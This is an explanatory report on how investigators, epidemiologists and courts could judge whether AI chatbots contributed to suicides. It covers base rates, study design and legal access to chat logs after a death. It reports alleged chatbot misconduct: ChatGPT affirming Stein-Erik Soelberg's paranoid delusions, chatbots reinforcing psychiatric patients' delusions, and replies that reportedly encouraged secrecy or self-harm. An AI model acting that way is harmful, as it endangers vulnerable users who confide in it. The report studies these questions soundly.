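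People are not always sincere with a chatbot. They use it to write fiction, test it, exaggerate and joke. Moore and colleagues had to revise their model's instructions many times before it could usually distinguish role-play from genuine statements. Someone who misleads a therapist might mislead a chatbot too. And if people mostly confide in a chatbot when they feel terrible, the log will underrepresent their better times. A four-day gap might be a holiday with friends or a hospital stay, and investigators would need relatives or other records to find out which.

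Reiley wrote in 2025 that "Harry didn't kill Sophie", though she thought ChatGPT had made it easier for her daughter to hide the worst. In 2026 she told NPR that without ChatGPT, Sophie's friend, therapist or parents would probably have learned more about her distress, and that "she might be alive today". The log shows that Sophie confided in ChatGPT while deceiving her therapist, but it can't show whether she would have told anyone else if she had never used a chatbot.

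## Comparing people who died with people who did not

Nobody can know what Sophie Rottenberg would have done if she had not used ChatGPT. Epidemiologists address this problem by comparing groups. If people who died had used chatbots in a certain way far more often than similar people who are still alive, the chatbots may have contributed to some of the deaths. If both groups had used them that way equally often, a case history that seems to implicate a chatbot may describe a coincidence.

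A psychological autopsy covers only someone who died, so even a perfect one can't provide a comparison with people who did not. Lawsuits and news reports almost never include people who had similar conversations with chatbots and lived, or people who died without having such conversations.

### Deaths expected by chance

In 2024, 48,824 people died by suicide in the United States, according to CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. About half of American adults use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). If chatbots had no effect on anyone, roughly 24,400 of the people who die by suicide in a year would still be chatbot users. Speaking of Suicide's *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025) counts 11 suicides publicly linked to chatbots since March 2023. Investigators who searched the phones of everyone who died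 by suicide could find thousands more links even if chatbots were harmless.

People who occasionally try a chatbot are very different from people who talk to one all day, so the table also shows the calculation for narrower kinds of use. The frequency figures come from Pew Research Center (2026), and those for single products come from Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026).

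| Kind of use | Share of US adults | Expected number among 48,824 suicides if chatbots have no effect |
|---|---|---|
| Any chatbot | about 50% | 24,400 |
| ChatGPT | 44% | 21,500 |
| Any chatbot, daily | about 25% | 12,200 |
| Any chatbot, almost constantly | 4% | 2,000 |
| Character.ai | 3% | 1,500 |

Most daily users will have written something to a chatbot within a day or so of their death, whatever caused it. These numbers are rough because they treat the people who die as typical adults, when about four in five are male and some are too young for Pew's survey. A better calculation would apply the rate of chatbot use in each age group and sex to the deaths in that group. This might change the totals by thousands, but coincidences would still far outnumber reported cases.

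None of this shows that chatbots are safe. If they raised the risk of suicide among their users by 5 percent, they would cause about 1,200 extra deaths a year, and someone reading one file at a time would struggle to tell these from the other 24,400. If they lowered the risk by 5 percent, they would prevent about as many deaths, and coroners would have no files on the people they saved.

National totals can't settle the matter either. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* reports that American suicides peaked at 49,476 in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released, and fell by about 650 over the next two years. CDC reports that the share of emergency visits that were for suspected suicide attempts fell by 20.8 percent among 12- to 17-year-olds between 2021 and 2025, but rose among adults aged 26 and over. The fall among teenagers is hard to reconcile with a very large harmful effect on that age group. But the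 988 crisis line also opened in 2022, and Scientific American's *Young adult suicide rates dropped after U.S. launched 988 hotline* reports that suicide fell most in the states where use of the line grew most. With several influences changing at once, 1,200 deaths caused or prevented by chatbots could easily go unnoticed in the totals.

### What OpenAI's and Altman's figures mean

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Chatterjee calculates that, with 900 million users, this would be 1.35 million people a week. The estimate is good evidence that people often bring up suicide with ChatGPT, but it does not show how many of them died, whether the replies helped, or whether they would have been less suicidal without ChatGPT.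 Any popular product can be expected to have many users who think about suicide, since about one in eight Americans between 18 and 25 seriously considered it in 2024, according to figures that Platformer cites.

The count is also uncertain. OpenAI warns that it may change significantly as the company's methods improve, and that a system sensitive enough to catch many of these rare conversations will also raise false alarms. Suppose the system flags 1,500 users in every million. If it wrongly flags one in 2,000 of the people who have no such intentions, about 500 of the 1,500 are mistakes. It may also miss people who use euphemisms, so the true number could be higher or lower.

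Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a different figure in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson. *I haven't had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes him as saying that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week worldwide. If 10 percent of them use ChatGPT, then 1,500 people a week may have talked to it and still died by suicide. This is a base-rate calculation like the one above, not a count of deaths from OpenAI's records. Altman assumed that ChatGPT users die by suicide as often as everyone else, so his figure would be the same whether ChatGPT prevented suicides or contributed to them. Many of the 1,500 may also have used it only for things like work or recipes.

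To compare death rates between groups of ChatGPT users, researchers would have to link accounts to death records. OpenAI holds the account data and governments hold the death records, and no published study appears to have combined them.

### How a case-control study works

Suicide is rare, so following living people until some of them die takes a long time. The American rate is 14.4 deaths per 100,000 people a year, according to the American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. Suicide* (2026). A case-control study is quicker because it starts with people who have already died, called cases. Researchers find similar living people, called controls, and compare how common a suspected cause was in each group. In a case-control psychological autopsy, they get this information from interviews and records.

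Almasi, Belso and colleagues (2009), in *Risk factors for suicide in Hungary*, compared 194 people who had died by suicide in and around Budapest with 194 controls. Among those who died, 67 had recently had a serious upset in a relationship, compared with 38 controls. The odds of such an upset are the number of people who had one divided by the number who did not, and the odds ratio compares the two groups:

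odds ratio = (67 / 127) / (38 / 156) ≈ 2.2

A ratio of 1 would mean that upsets were equally common in both groups. Because suicide is rare, a ratio of 2.2 means that people who had an upset died by suicide at a little over twice the rate of people who did not. The published ratio, which accounts for how the researchers paired people, is 2.26. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.38 to 3.69, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest increase in risk to a nearly fourfold one.

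Pairing, or matching, keeps obvious differences between the groups from distorting the comparison. Each control in Budapest was the same sex as the person who died, went to the same doctor's practice, and was born within three years of them. Matching by age would matter even more in a chatbot study. Pew Research Center's *Majorities of adults under 50 now use ChatGPT* (2026) puts usage at 61 percent among adults under 30 and 19 percent among those 65 and over. If the people who died were mostly young and the controls mostly old, ChatGPT would look dangerous only because young people use it more.

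The dates need to match as well. In Budapest, the researchers asked about the controls' lives up to the day of the interview, usually several months after the matching death, because they worried that informants would not remember an earlier period well. That was sensible for divorces and debts. But the share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34 percent in 2025 to 44 percent in 2026 (though the wording of the question changed), so controls interviewed months later would have had more opportunity to use it, which could hide a real harm. Dated chat logs would let researchers compare the same calendar weeks.

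### How many people a study would need

Suppose that 10 percent of controls had a certain kind of conversation with a chatbot, and that the true odds ratio is 2. The odds among controls are 0.10 / 0.90, or 0.111. Doubling them gives 0.222, which means that 18.2 percent of the people who died had such conversations. Researchers usually want at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80 percent power, and accept a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is none. The number of people they need in each group is then

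n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.182 × 0.818) / (0.182 − 0.10)² ≈ 280

where 1.96 corresponds to the risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the power. Almasi and colleagues made a similar calculation and aimed for 200 people in each group. That would have given them 85 percent power to detect an odds ratio of 2.3 for something that 12.5 percent of controls had experienced.

Finding 280 willing families is difficult. In Ireland, McMahon, Greiner and colleagues (2022), in *Psychosocial and psychiatric factors preceding death by suicide*, identified 132 consecutive suicides and probable suicides in Cork city and county between June 2014 and September 2017. They interviewed relatives of only 35 of these people, or 26.5 percent. One of the three local coroners did not let them approach families, which ruled out 49 deaths. They could not reach 17 families, another 25 refused, and 8 files had no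 details for the next of kin. (These losses add up to 99, although only 97 deaths lacked an interview.)

The researchers also recruited just 53 controls, 40.2 percent of the number needed for one per death. Some doctors refused to help or could not identify suitable patients, and some patients declined. At this rate, collecting 280 family interviews in Cork would take about 26 years.

Almasi and colleagues did much better, interviewing informants for 194 of the 262 deaths they followed up, or 74 percent. They spoke to relatives in person when the relatives came to collect the paperwork for a funeral, and half of the interviews took place within five days of the death. Most of those who refused were too distressed to talk, and an ethics committee might reasonably object to approaching families so soon. A chatbot study would probably need to recruit from several regions or countries.

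### When controls answer for themselves

Researchers can interview controls but not the people who died, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. Almasi and colleagues asked each of their 194 controls to nominate an informant, but 129 answered the questions themselves. When they repeated the analysis with only the 65 controls who had informants and the 65 deaths matched to them, most odds ratios were somewhat larger. The ratio for upsets in relationships rose from 2.26 to 5.25.

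This is probably because people know more about their own troubles than their relatives do. Almost 20 percent of all the controls had recently had an upset of this kind, compared with only 9 percent of the controls described by someone else. Or these 65 people may have had calmer lives, since 52 of their informants were their partners. The confidence interval for the larger ratio is also very wide, from 1.80 to 15.29.

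In the Cork study, relatives answered for the people who died, while the controls answered for themselves. Humiliation appeared to be less common among the people who died (31.4 percent) than among the controls (37.7 percent). Histories of abuse were about equally common in both groups, which surprised McMahon and colleagues. They suspected that relatives had forgotten the abuse or were reluctant to report it.

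The same problem could make a chatbot look protective when it has no effect. Suppose that 20 percent of people in both groups talk to a chatbot late at night, but relatives notice only half of those who do. The study would record 10 percent among the people who died and 20 percent among the controls, for an odds ratio of 0.44. Researchers can avoid this by interviewing relatives about everyone or, preferably, using chat logs for everyone. Controls would have to consent to sharing their logs, and people with embarrassing or alarming logs might be the least willing.

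### Why "used a chatbot" is too broad

Suppose that half of the population uses chatbots, mostly to ask about things like cooking, homework or work. One user in ten has conversations that double the risk of suicide, and the other users' conversations don't affect it. Users as a group would then have a risk only 10 percent higher than non-users, and a study would need about 6,900 people who died and 6,900 who did not to detect the difference. A study that looked only for the dangerous conversations, which 5 percent of the population would have, would need about 510 people in each group.

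Chatbots also differ widely from one another. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026 for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Every chatbot recommended outside help when the simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts. When the user declined, Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending it at once, while Gemini 3.7 Flash usually continued through ten refusals. In all five products tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner. Persistence alone does not make a response good, though, because Gemini 3.7 Flash rarely asked whether the user was safe, whereas Claude Opus 5.5 asked in every reply after a refusal.

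The replies people receive can also depend on how they reach a model. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* reports that, for the riskiest questions, the companies' own websites gave a direct answer 4.6 percent of the time, compared with 24.8 percent for the interfaces that outside developers use to build apps. A study that recorded only the model's name could therefore group together people who received very different replies.

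Researchers need to define the exposure as something that happened in the conversations, such as telling a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in the four weeks before the death, or receiving a reply that discouraged the person from telling anyone. They should choose the definition before they open the logs, because if they test 20 harmless kinds of conversation at the 5 percent level, they can expect one to look dangerous by chance. The definition also can't be too narrow. If only 1 percent of controls had received a certain kind of reply, detecting an odds ratio of 2 would take about 2,400 people in each group.

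### People in distress may seek out chatbots

The most serious difficulty is confounding, where another factor leads to both the suspected cause and the outcome. People in crisis are more likely to die by suicide and may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that nearly a third of adults who use generative AI turn to it for help with their mental health, compared with almost half of users in severe distress.

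A large difference in distress between the people who died and the controls can by itself produce a convincing association between chatbot use and suicide. Suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide, and that 50 percent of severely distressed people and 30 percent of everyone else use them for support. Suppose also that 80 percent of the people who died were severely distressed, compared with 10 percent of the controls. Then 46 percent of the people who died would have used a chatbot for support, compared with 32 percent of the controls, and the odds ratio would be 1.8.

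The groups could differ in more than illness. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, questioned 202 people who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support. Most were already receiving care, and the most common reason respondents gave for using AI was that they did not want to burden other people. Feeling like a burden is associated with suicidal thoughts, so researchers who recorded only diagnoses would miss an important difference between people who confide in chatbots and people who don't.

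The best controls would be people who went through a similar crisis and survived. But McMahon and colleagues excluded controls with a history of high-risk self-harm, perhaps to protect them. In a chatbot study, this exclusion would remove many people who had discussed suicide with a chatbot and lived, making chatbots look more dangerous than they are.

Researchers can also adjust for distress statistically, but the result depends on when the distress was measured. If a chatbot made someone more hopeless over the autumn, comparing that person with equally hopeless controls in December would hide part of the harm. Medical records from before the heavy chatbot use began would be a better basis for the comparison.

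### Comparing people with their own earlier weeks

Another approach is the case-crossover study, in which each person who died serves as their own control. Researchers check whether something happened more often just before the death than in an earlier period. Childhood, personality and long-standing illness are the same in both periods, so they cannot explain a difference between them.

Suppose researchers have complete logs for 200 people who died, and look for all-night chatbot sessions in the last week of life and in a week two months earlier. Thirty people had such a session only in the last week, and 12 had one only in the earlier week. The other 158 had one in both weeks or in neither, so they do not affect the odds ratio. The odds ratio is 30 / 12, or 2.5, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1.3 to 4.9.

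Some of that increase may just be growth in chatbot use. To allow for this, researchers can make the same comparison among living users over the same dates. If their odds ratio is 1.25, the corrected figure is 2.5 / 1.25, or 2. The choice of the earlier week also matters. If harm builds up over days or weeks, as *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues, comparing the last day with the day before would show little difference.

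This design still does not control for distress that comes and goes. Someone who loses a job may stop sleeping, spend the night talking to a chatbot and become suicidal in the same week. In Budapest, adverse life events had an odds ratio of 5.00 when they fell within the last month and 3.15 within the last six months. Crises therefore tend to cluster in the weeks that researchers would check for chatbot use.

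Model updates could help separate a chatbot's influence from the user's distress. An update may change the replies that millions of people receive, and it happens on a known date that is unrelated to events in their lives. Researchers could compare death rates between people who disclosed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot shortly before an update and people who did so shortly after. They would need data from one of the largest companies, because few of these people would die in any one month.

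### What population studies have found

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case-control or cohort study of chatbot use and death by suicide. Researchers have mostly studied depression, suicidal thoughts and people's own reports of harm.

*Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* reports a survey of 20,847 American adults, in which people who used AI daily had 30 percent higher odds of at least moderate depression. The survey can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first. HMP Global Learning Network's *US Study Finds No Link Between AI Use and Depression* describes another study, in which researchers tried to estimate the effect of frequent use and found almost none. On a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, the difference between frequent users and other people was −0.18 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.94 to 0.59).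 That makes a large average effect on depression unlikely, but it reveals little about a small number of people in danger.

The results would be consistent with each other if depressed people turn to AI more often than AI makes people depressed. Some evidence for this comes from a study that followed Chinese adolescents over time. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026).

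That review also includes more worrying results from a survey of 3,466 American adolescents, 14.7 percent of whom said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. Nobody checked their answers against chat logs, and the survey does not show how many acted on what they read. Nagata and colleagues conclude that the evidence so far does not indicate that chatbots directly cause suicidal thoughts or behaviour.

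Health records and clinics have supplied individual cases. Aarhus University's *New research* describes a search of the records of nearly 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients. The search found several patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made them worse, mainly by reinforcing delusions. NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) adds that the harms may have included worse suicidal thoughts. The search could find only what clinicians had recorded, so it cannot show how often this happens. In *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort*, an audit of 28 patients in Nigeria, three said that their suicidal thoughts had worsened after a chatbot seemed to reject or dismiss them. Neither study compared these patients with similar people who did not use chatbots.

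There is also evidence of benefit. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, a handful of studies suggest that AI tools built for mental health can reduce symptoms. Speaking of Suicide mentions accounts of people whom ChatGPT helped through a suicidal crisis. But Varadarajan and colleagues point out that trials of these tools tend to exclude people at high risk, so the results may not apply to someone who tells a general-purpose chatbot about a plan to die. In their survey, people with and without recent suicidal thoughts reported benefits, but those with such thoughts described more harmful replies and relied on AI more.

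### What an average leaves open

These comparisons do not show whether a chatbot caused a particular death, which is what a family or a coroner wants to know. Laura Reiley wants to know whether her daughter would have confided in someone else without ChatGPT, and an odds ratio of 1 would not answer that. If chatbots caused 300 deaths a year and prevented 300 others, 300 families would be right to blame them even though the average effect would be zero.

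An odds ratio of 2 wouldn't prove her right either. If it reflected only a real effect, about half of the deaths among people with that kind of chatbot use would be in excess of the number expected without it, since (2 − 1) / 2 = 0.5. But the study could not identify which deaths these were. Of two people who received the same reply, one might have died whatever the chatbot wrote.

A good comparison could still change how a coroner interprets a chat log. Suppose a study found that people who disclose suicidal thoughts die more often when a chatbot encourages secrecy than when it suggests telling a friend, even among people who were equally distressed beforehand. A reply encouraging secrecy would then be stronger evidence that the chatbot contributed to a death. The coroner would still have to find out what the person did after reading it, from later messages and from anyone who saw that person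 in the following days.

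## Who can obtain the logs after a death

A coroner can study those later messages only if a copy still exists and somebody hands it over. Sophie Rottenberg's log was found because her best friend thought to look for it. If nobody can open the dead person's account, an investigator has to rely on the police, a coroner's order, a lawsuit or a request by the estate to get the log.

### The person's own device

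A relative who knows the passcode can often open the chatbot's app and read whatever the account still shows. Many services also let users download their history, as Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) notes. Police sometimes use a passcode to get chats too. In an American vandalism case described in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment*, police said the suspect gave them the passcode and they found incriminating ChatGPT conversations on the phone.

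Reading the chats through the dead person's account is quick and does not require a company's agreement. But the account shows only part of the complete log and omits deleted messages and safety flags. A relative who explores the app can damage the evidence by deleting a chat or typing a new message, so a trained examiner should copy the device first if the family is willing to wait.

### A request by the estate

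After a death, the executor or court-appointed administrator who takes charge of the person's property can ask the chatbot company for the chats. In the United States, the company may refuse by citing the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that bars companies from disclosing the contents of communications they carry or store. Exceptions include a criminal warrant and the user's consent.

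An executor may be able to consent for someone who has died. According to veda.ng, a personal website, the highest court in Massachusetts held in *Ajemian v. Yahoo!* (2017) that personal representatives could lawfully consent to the release of a dead man's e-mails. The ruling allowed Yahoo to release the e-mails but did not require it to.

Under RUFADAA, a model state law on digital property, if the user named someone to have access in an online tool, that choice takes priority over the will, and the will takes priority over the company's terms of service. The same website reports that ChatGPT has no such tool, and that a will that mentions only Gmail would not by itself give access to a ChatGPT account. Most people's executors would therefore depend on OpenAI's willingness to grant access.

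The estate of Suzanne Adams says in a lawsuit that OpenAI declined to give it the full history of her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed Adams, who was 83, before he died by suicide. The estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft on December 11, 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had helped direct Soelberg's delusions at his mother. Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (2025) that he had posted several hours of videos in which he scrolled through his conversations with ChatGPT, which told him that he was not mentally ill and affirmed his suspicion that people were conspiring against him. The public chats contain no specific discussion of killing himself or his mother.

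OpenAI called the deaths "an incredibly heartbreaking situation" and said it would review the filings, but did not address the merits of the allegations. The videos cannot replace the log, because they are excerpts that Soelberg chose. They can't show, for example, whether ChatGPT ever suggested he speak to a mental health professional, which the lawsuit says it did not.

Adams had never used ChatGPT, so her estate could hardly consent to disclosure on her son's behalf. Soelberg's estate is better placed to consent. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, filed a separate federal lawsuit on December 29, 2025. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), the federal case concerns his suicide and the state case concerns the killing of his mother.

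OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the case or pause it while the state case went ahead, according to Mealey's *OpenAI Says State Action Should Take Lead In ChatGPT Murder-Suicide Case* (2026). Chief Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026, because he doubted that the state case would resolve the federal one, Courthouse News reported. His ruling let both cases continue but did not decide who may see the chats.

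### Police powers

American police can use a warrant to get chats from the company that runs the chatbot. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) quotes OpenAI's policy of disclosing user content to law enforcement only in response to "a valid warrant or equivalent". It also reports that the FBI used a warrant to obtain a suspect's prompts to Grok, a chatbot made by xAI. With a warrant, police can get messages that are no longer on the phone, if the company still has them. But to get a warrant, police need grounds to suspect a crime, which they usually lack after a suicide.

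English police had the same problem after Julian "Jools" Sweeney died on April 13, 2022, aged 14. His best friend had spent the afternoon and evening with him and thought he was behaving normally. An officer with no training in digital forensics looked through Julian's phone by hand. She could not see his Snapchat messages because the app had logged out. TikTok refused to release data without a court order. She could not get one because she was not investigating an indictable offence, meaning one serious enough for a jury trial. The inquest that September lasted less than 30 minutes.

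Julian's mother, Ellen Roome, later sold her business to focus on finding out what had happened. She identified two more TikTok accounts and obtained data showing about 30 logins a day. A former police investigator she hired found that a stranger had sent Julian a suspicious link on Instagram a week before he died, and that Julian may have lost control of his account by clicking it. Roome has suggested that her son was attempting a dangerous online challenge and did not mean to die.

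On July 16, 2026, more than four years after the death, the High Court quashed the first inquest and ordered another. In *R (Roome) v Senior Coroner for Gloucestershire*, Warby and Williams (2026) held that a new inquest was "desirable in the interests of justice". The police had only partly examined Julian's devices, had no data from social media companies, and had not spoken to some of the people in contact with him on the day he died. The judges did not find that TikTok had played a part in his death, and they stressed that only some of the new lines of inquiry concerned it. Doughty Street Chambers (2026) suggests in a note on the case that the new witnesses, or Roome's account of how she found her son, might have been enough to justify a new inquest.

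### A coroner's order in England and Wales

Under Schedule 5 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, coroners who do not suspect a crime can still require people and organisations to produce evidence about a death at any age. Parliament has since added powers involving the communications regulator, Ofcom, for the deaths of children.

| Law | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Online Safety Act 2023, section 101 | Lets Ofcom, at a coroner's request, require an online service to provide information about a dead child's use of it | In force |
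| Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Lets Ofcom, at a coroner's request, send a data preservation notice, which orders a service to keep the child's data for a year | In force since September 30, 2025 |
| Crime and Policing Act 2026, section 247 ("Jools' Law") | Requires coroners to notify Ofcom within five working days of learning of a death at ages 5 to 17, so that Ofcom sends preservation notices as a matter of course; these last six months at first | Mostly not in force as of late July 2026 |

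A preservation notice only stops the company from deleting data. The coroner still has to request the data separately.

Section 247 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* exempts deaths that a coroner has no duty to investigate and deaths where the coroner is satisfied that the child's online activity is irrelevant. As of late July 2026, the only part of the section in force was a provision that lets regulations about which services receive notices refer to documents that change over time. Until the rest takes effect, coroners have to ask for each notice, and a notice lasts a year.

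Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* records a disagreement in the House of Lords in March 2026 about whether the new rules go far enough. Baroness Kidron, who had campaigned for them with bereaved parents, objected that they give coroners too much freedom to call online data irrelevant, because coroners tend to underestimate how quickly it disappears. She also pointed out that 45 percent of inquests take longer than six months.

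The minister, Baroness Levitt, replied that the six months are for deciding whether the data matters, not for completing the inquest, and that coroners can extend a notice simply by deciding to. This is a fair answer as long as nobody forgets to extend a notice. Notices that continued until the coroner cancelled them would be safer, though companies would then keep more irrelevant data.

It is less clear which chatbots these powers cover. As passed in 2023, the Online Safety Act mainly regulates search services and services on which users can encounter one another's content. Applying those definitions suggests the following, although a court could disagree:

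- Character.ai probably falls within the powers, because users can publish characters for other people to talk to.
- Meta's chatbot probably does too when it is part of a social network such as Instagram.
- ChatGPT and Gemini probably count as search services when they search the web. A company could argue that a private conversation without a search is different.
- A simple companion app that neither searches the web nor lets users share anything probably falls outside them.

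Levitt said the regulations should be able to cover new services as they become popular with children. Ministers could use the regulations to remove some of this doubt about chatbots.

The child provisions don't apply when someone dies at 18 or older, as Charlotte Leader did. A coroner can still use the general power to demand evidence, but cannot have Ofcom order the company to preserve an adult's data. The coroner may also struggle to enforce a demand against a company that keeps the data in the United States.

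Section 101 does not always produce evidence, even when the person who died was a child and the service is one of the largest in the world. Leo Barber was 16 when he died in November 2023, after a severe deterioration in his mental health. According to the report published by the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, the coroner, Edmund Gritt, asked Ofcom to use section 101 to obtain evidence from Google about Leo's online activity, but Google provided nothing. Gritt understood Google's position to be that Google LLC, an American company, held the data and that American law prohibited it from complying. He expressed no view on whether this was correct.

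The investigation could continue only because Leo's parents gave the police what they believed were his usernames and passwords. The police found that he had joined an online forum about suicide three months before he died. Gritt saw no posts that expressly incited Leo to end his life, and thought Leo was probably already suicidal when he joined. But Gritt found that a vulnerable person could find approval for the decision on the forum, and concluded that it "probably would have acted to reinforce his decision" and so contributed to the death. Leo had also read other material there that the inquest never saw.

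Gritt wrote to Google that without the passwords his investigation would have been "frustrated and incomplete". If the family had not known them, the coroner could not have made any finding about the forum. Baroness Kidron told the Lords in March 2026 that the conflict between section 101 and American law was still unresolved, almost two years after the previous government promised to make it a priority. The same conflict could block a request for conversations with Gemini, ChatGPT or any other chatbot whose American owner takes Google's view.

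### Disclosure in a lawsuit

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. This can produce the most complete record, including safety flags and model versions, because the chatbot company is a party and the court can order it to search its systems. But someone has to sue first, and the case may take years. A judge may also seal the documents, or the parties may settle before anyone else sees them.

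*Colorado Lawyer* explains that the Stored Communications Act has no exception for civil subpoenas, so a lawyer probably cannot use one to get chats from OpenAI when the company is not a party to the case. The lawyer can instead demand them from an opponent who controls the account. In *Flagg v. City of Detroit*, a court ordered the city to authorise the release of text messages held by its pager company. By the same reasoning, an estate that sues OpenAI may have to hand over the dead person's chats with a competing chatbot if it can log in to that account.

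A ruling on December 3, 2026, casts doubt on whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots. It came in lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself. OpenAI wanted the court to keep her ChatGPT logs sealed. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. She ordered the logs released on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.

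Corley was deciding whether to keep documents secret, and another judge who hears fuller arguments could disagree. Pfefferkorn makes a good case that the Act does apply. She points out that courts have for more than 20 years treated what a person's browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, even though the recipient is a computer. A prompt to a chatbot is much the same, and she argues that the Act also protects the reply. A federal agent cited the Act when he sought a warrant for ChatGPT data, but Pfefferkorn admits that he may have copied the wording from an older application.

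The California Court of Appeal ruled that the Stored Communications Act doesn't cover Meta and Snap because they can access and use their customers' information for their own business. That reasoning might apply to a company that trains its models on users' chats. The digital-rights group EFF urged the California Supreme Court to overturn the decision, warning that it would let companies voluntarily disclose users' messages to other corporations.

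If the Act does not cover chatbots, OpenAI could no longer cite it when refusing a request from an English coroner or an American executor. But the company could still refuse, and living users would lose an important protection. A narrow exception for death investigations, with a duty on companies to comply, would serve bereaved families better. It would also help in cases like Leo Barber's, where the evidence may include e-mails, which the Act more clearly protects.

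### How ordinary deletion destroys evidence

Companies may delete data before anyone tells them that a user has died. TikTok deleted some of Julian Sweeney's behavioural data under its normal policy before it learned of his death, but it still had other records, including his login history and the videos he had liked. Ofcom's *Preserving information about a child’s online activity following a coroner’s request* (2025) warns that some platforms automatically delete data after an account has been inactive for a certain period.

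Chatbot conversations can disappear even faster. A saved chat may stay in the account for months, as Rottenberg's did, but OpenAI normally kept temporary chats for only 30 days, according to Willison in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*. If a 15-year-old has a temporary chat on the day she dies, and the coroner learns of the death the next day and takes the full five working days to notify Ofcom, about three weeks remain to stop the deletion. A temporary chat from 25 days before her death could be deleted before the coroner's deadline. If the coroner waits two months for a police report, every temporary chat from before her death will have been deleted.

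On May 13, 2025, in a copyright case, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because The New York Times thought they might contain copies of its articles. The order covered ordinary ChatGPT users but not business customers on the Enterprise plan, according to VentureBeat (2025). Willison (2025) reports that a new order on October 9 ended the general duty to keep chats but left the logs already saved available for the case.

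Temporary chats from the weeks before Soelberg's death in August 2025 may therefore still exist, but any from before Rottenberg's death in February 2025 have probably been deleted. OpenAI put the saved data in a separate store that only a small legal and security team could open, so an investigator should ask about it specifically.

Investigators therefore need to preserve the data before they know whether a chatbot was relevant to the death. Doughty Street Chambers argue that it is difficult to justify not asking for the data, since a coroner cannot know in advance how much it will help. The chambers also warn that the right accounts will be hard to find straight after a death, because a child may have several with the same company.

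### The privacy of the dead and the people they wrote about

Someone who hid their suicidal thoughts from their parents might not have wanted those parents to read 1,800 pages of private conversation. A company that automatically sent every log to the next of kin could also give an abusive father his daughter's account of the abuse. European data protection law generally protects only living people, so it does not settle whether relatives should receive the logs.

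Other people also have a claim to privacy. Levitt argued that keeping data irrelevant to a child's death would involve a disproportionate amount of information about third parties, and so risk breaching Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. Unlike a social media account, a chatbot log usually contains no messages written by other people. But the user may have described a friend's abortion or a brother's drug use, and neither the friend nor the brother would know that the record exists.

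Wide access also raises a serious concern about people who are still alive. If users expect their families to read everything after they die, some may stop confiding in chatbots without confiding in anyone else. Sam Altman has called for an "AI privilege" and thinks that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor", but the comparison with doctors does not support complete secrecy, because investigators routinely read the medical records of people who have died.

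OpenAI also has an interest in secrecy when it is the defendant, so courts should examine its privacy arguments closely. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Corley noted that the British Columbia government opposed sealing the logs and that no person or organisation in the province had asserted a privacy interest. People named in a sealed log may not know they are in it, which weakens the second point.

Removing names protects privacy better in a large collection of logs than in the log of a single person who died. In the copyright case, Wang ordered OpenAI to share 20 million ChatGPT logs with the newspapers' lawyers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports that she was satisfied with the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the logs. National Law Review adds that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision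 in full. But removing Adam Raine's name from his log would not hide whose it was, and anyone who knew his family could identify the people in it.

A neutral custodian might protect privacy without losing the evidence. This would be a body independent of the company, the family and their lawyers, much like the neutral organisation that people in the Dutch study wanted to run psychological autopsies. It could work as follows:

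1. The company sends the custodian a complete copy within days of learning about the death. The custodian records a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the contents.
2. Nobody reads the log until a coroner, a court or the estate gives a reason.
3. A trained reader removes details about other people that have no bearing on the death, and gives the coroner, the family and the company the same edited copy.
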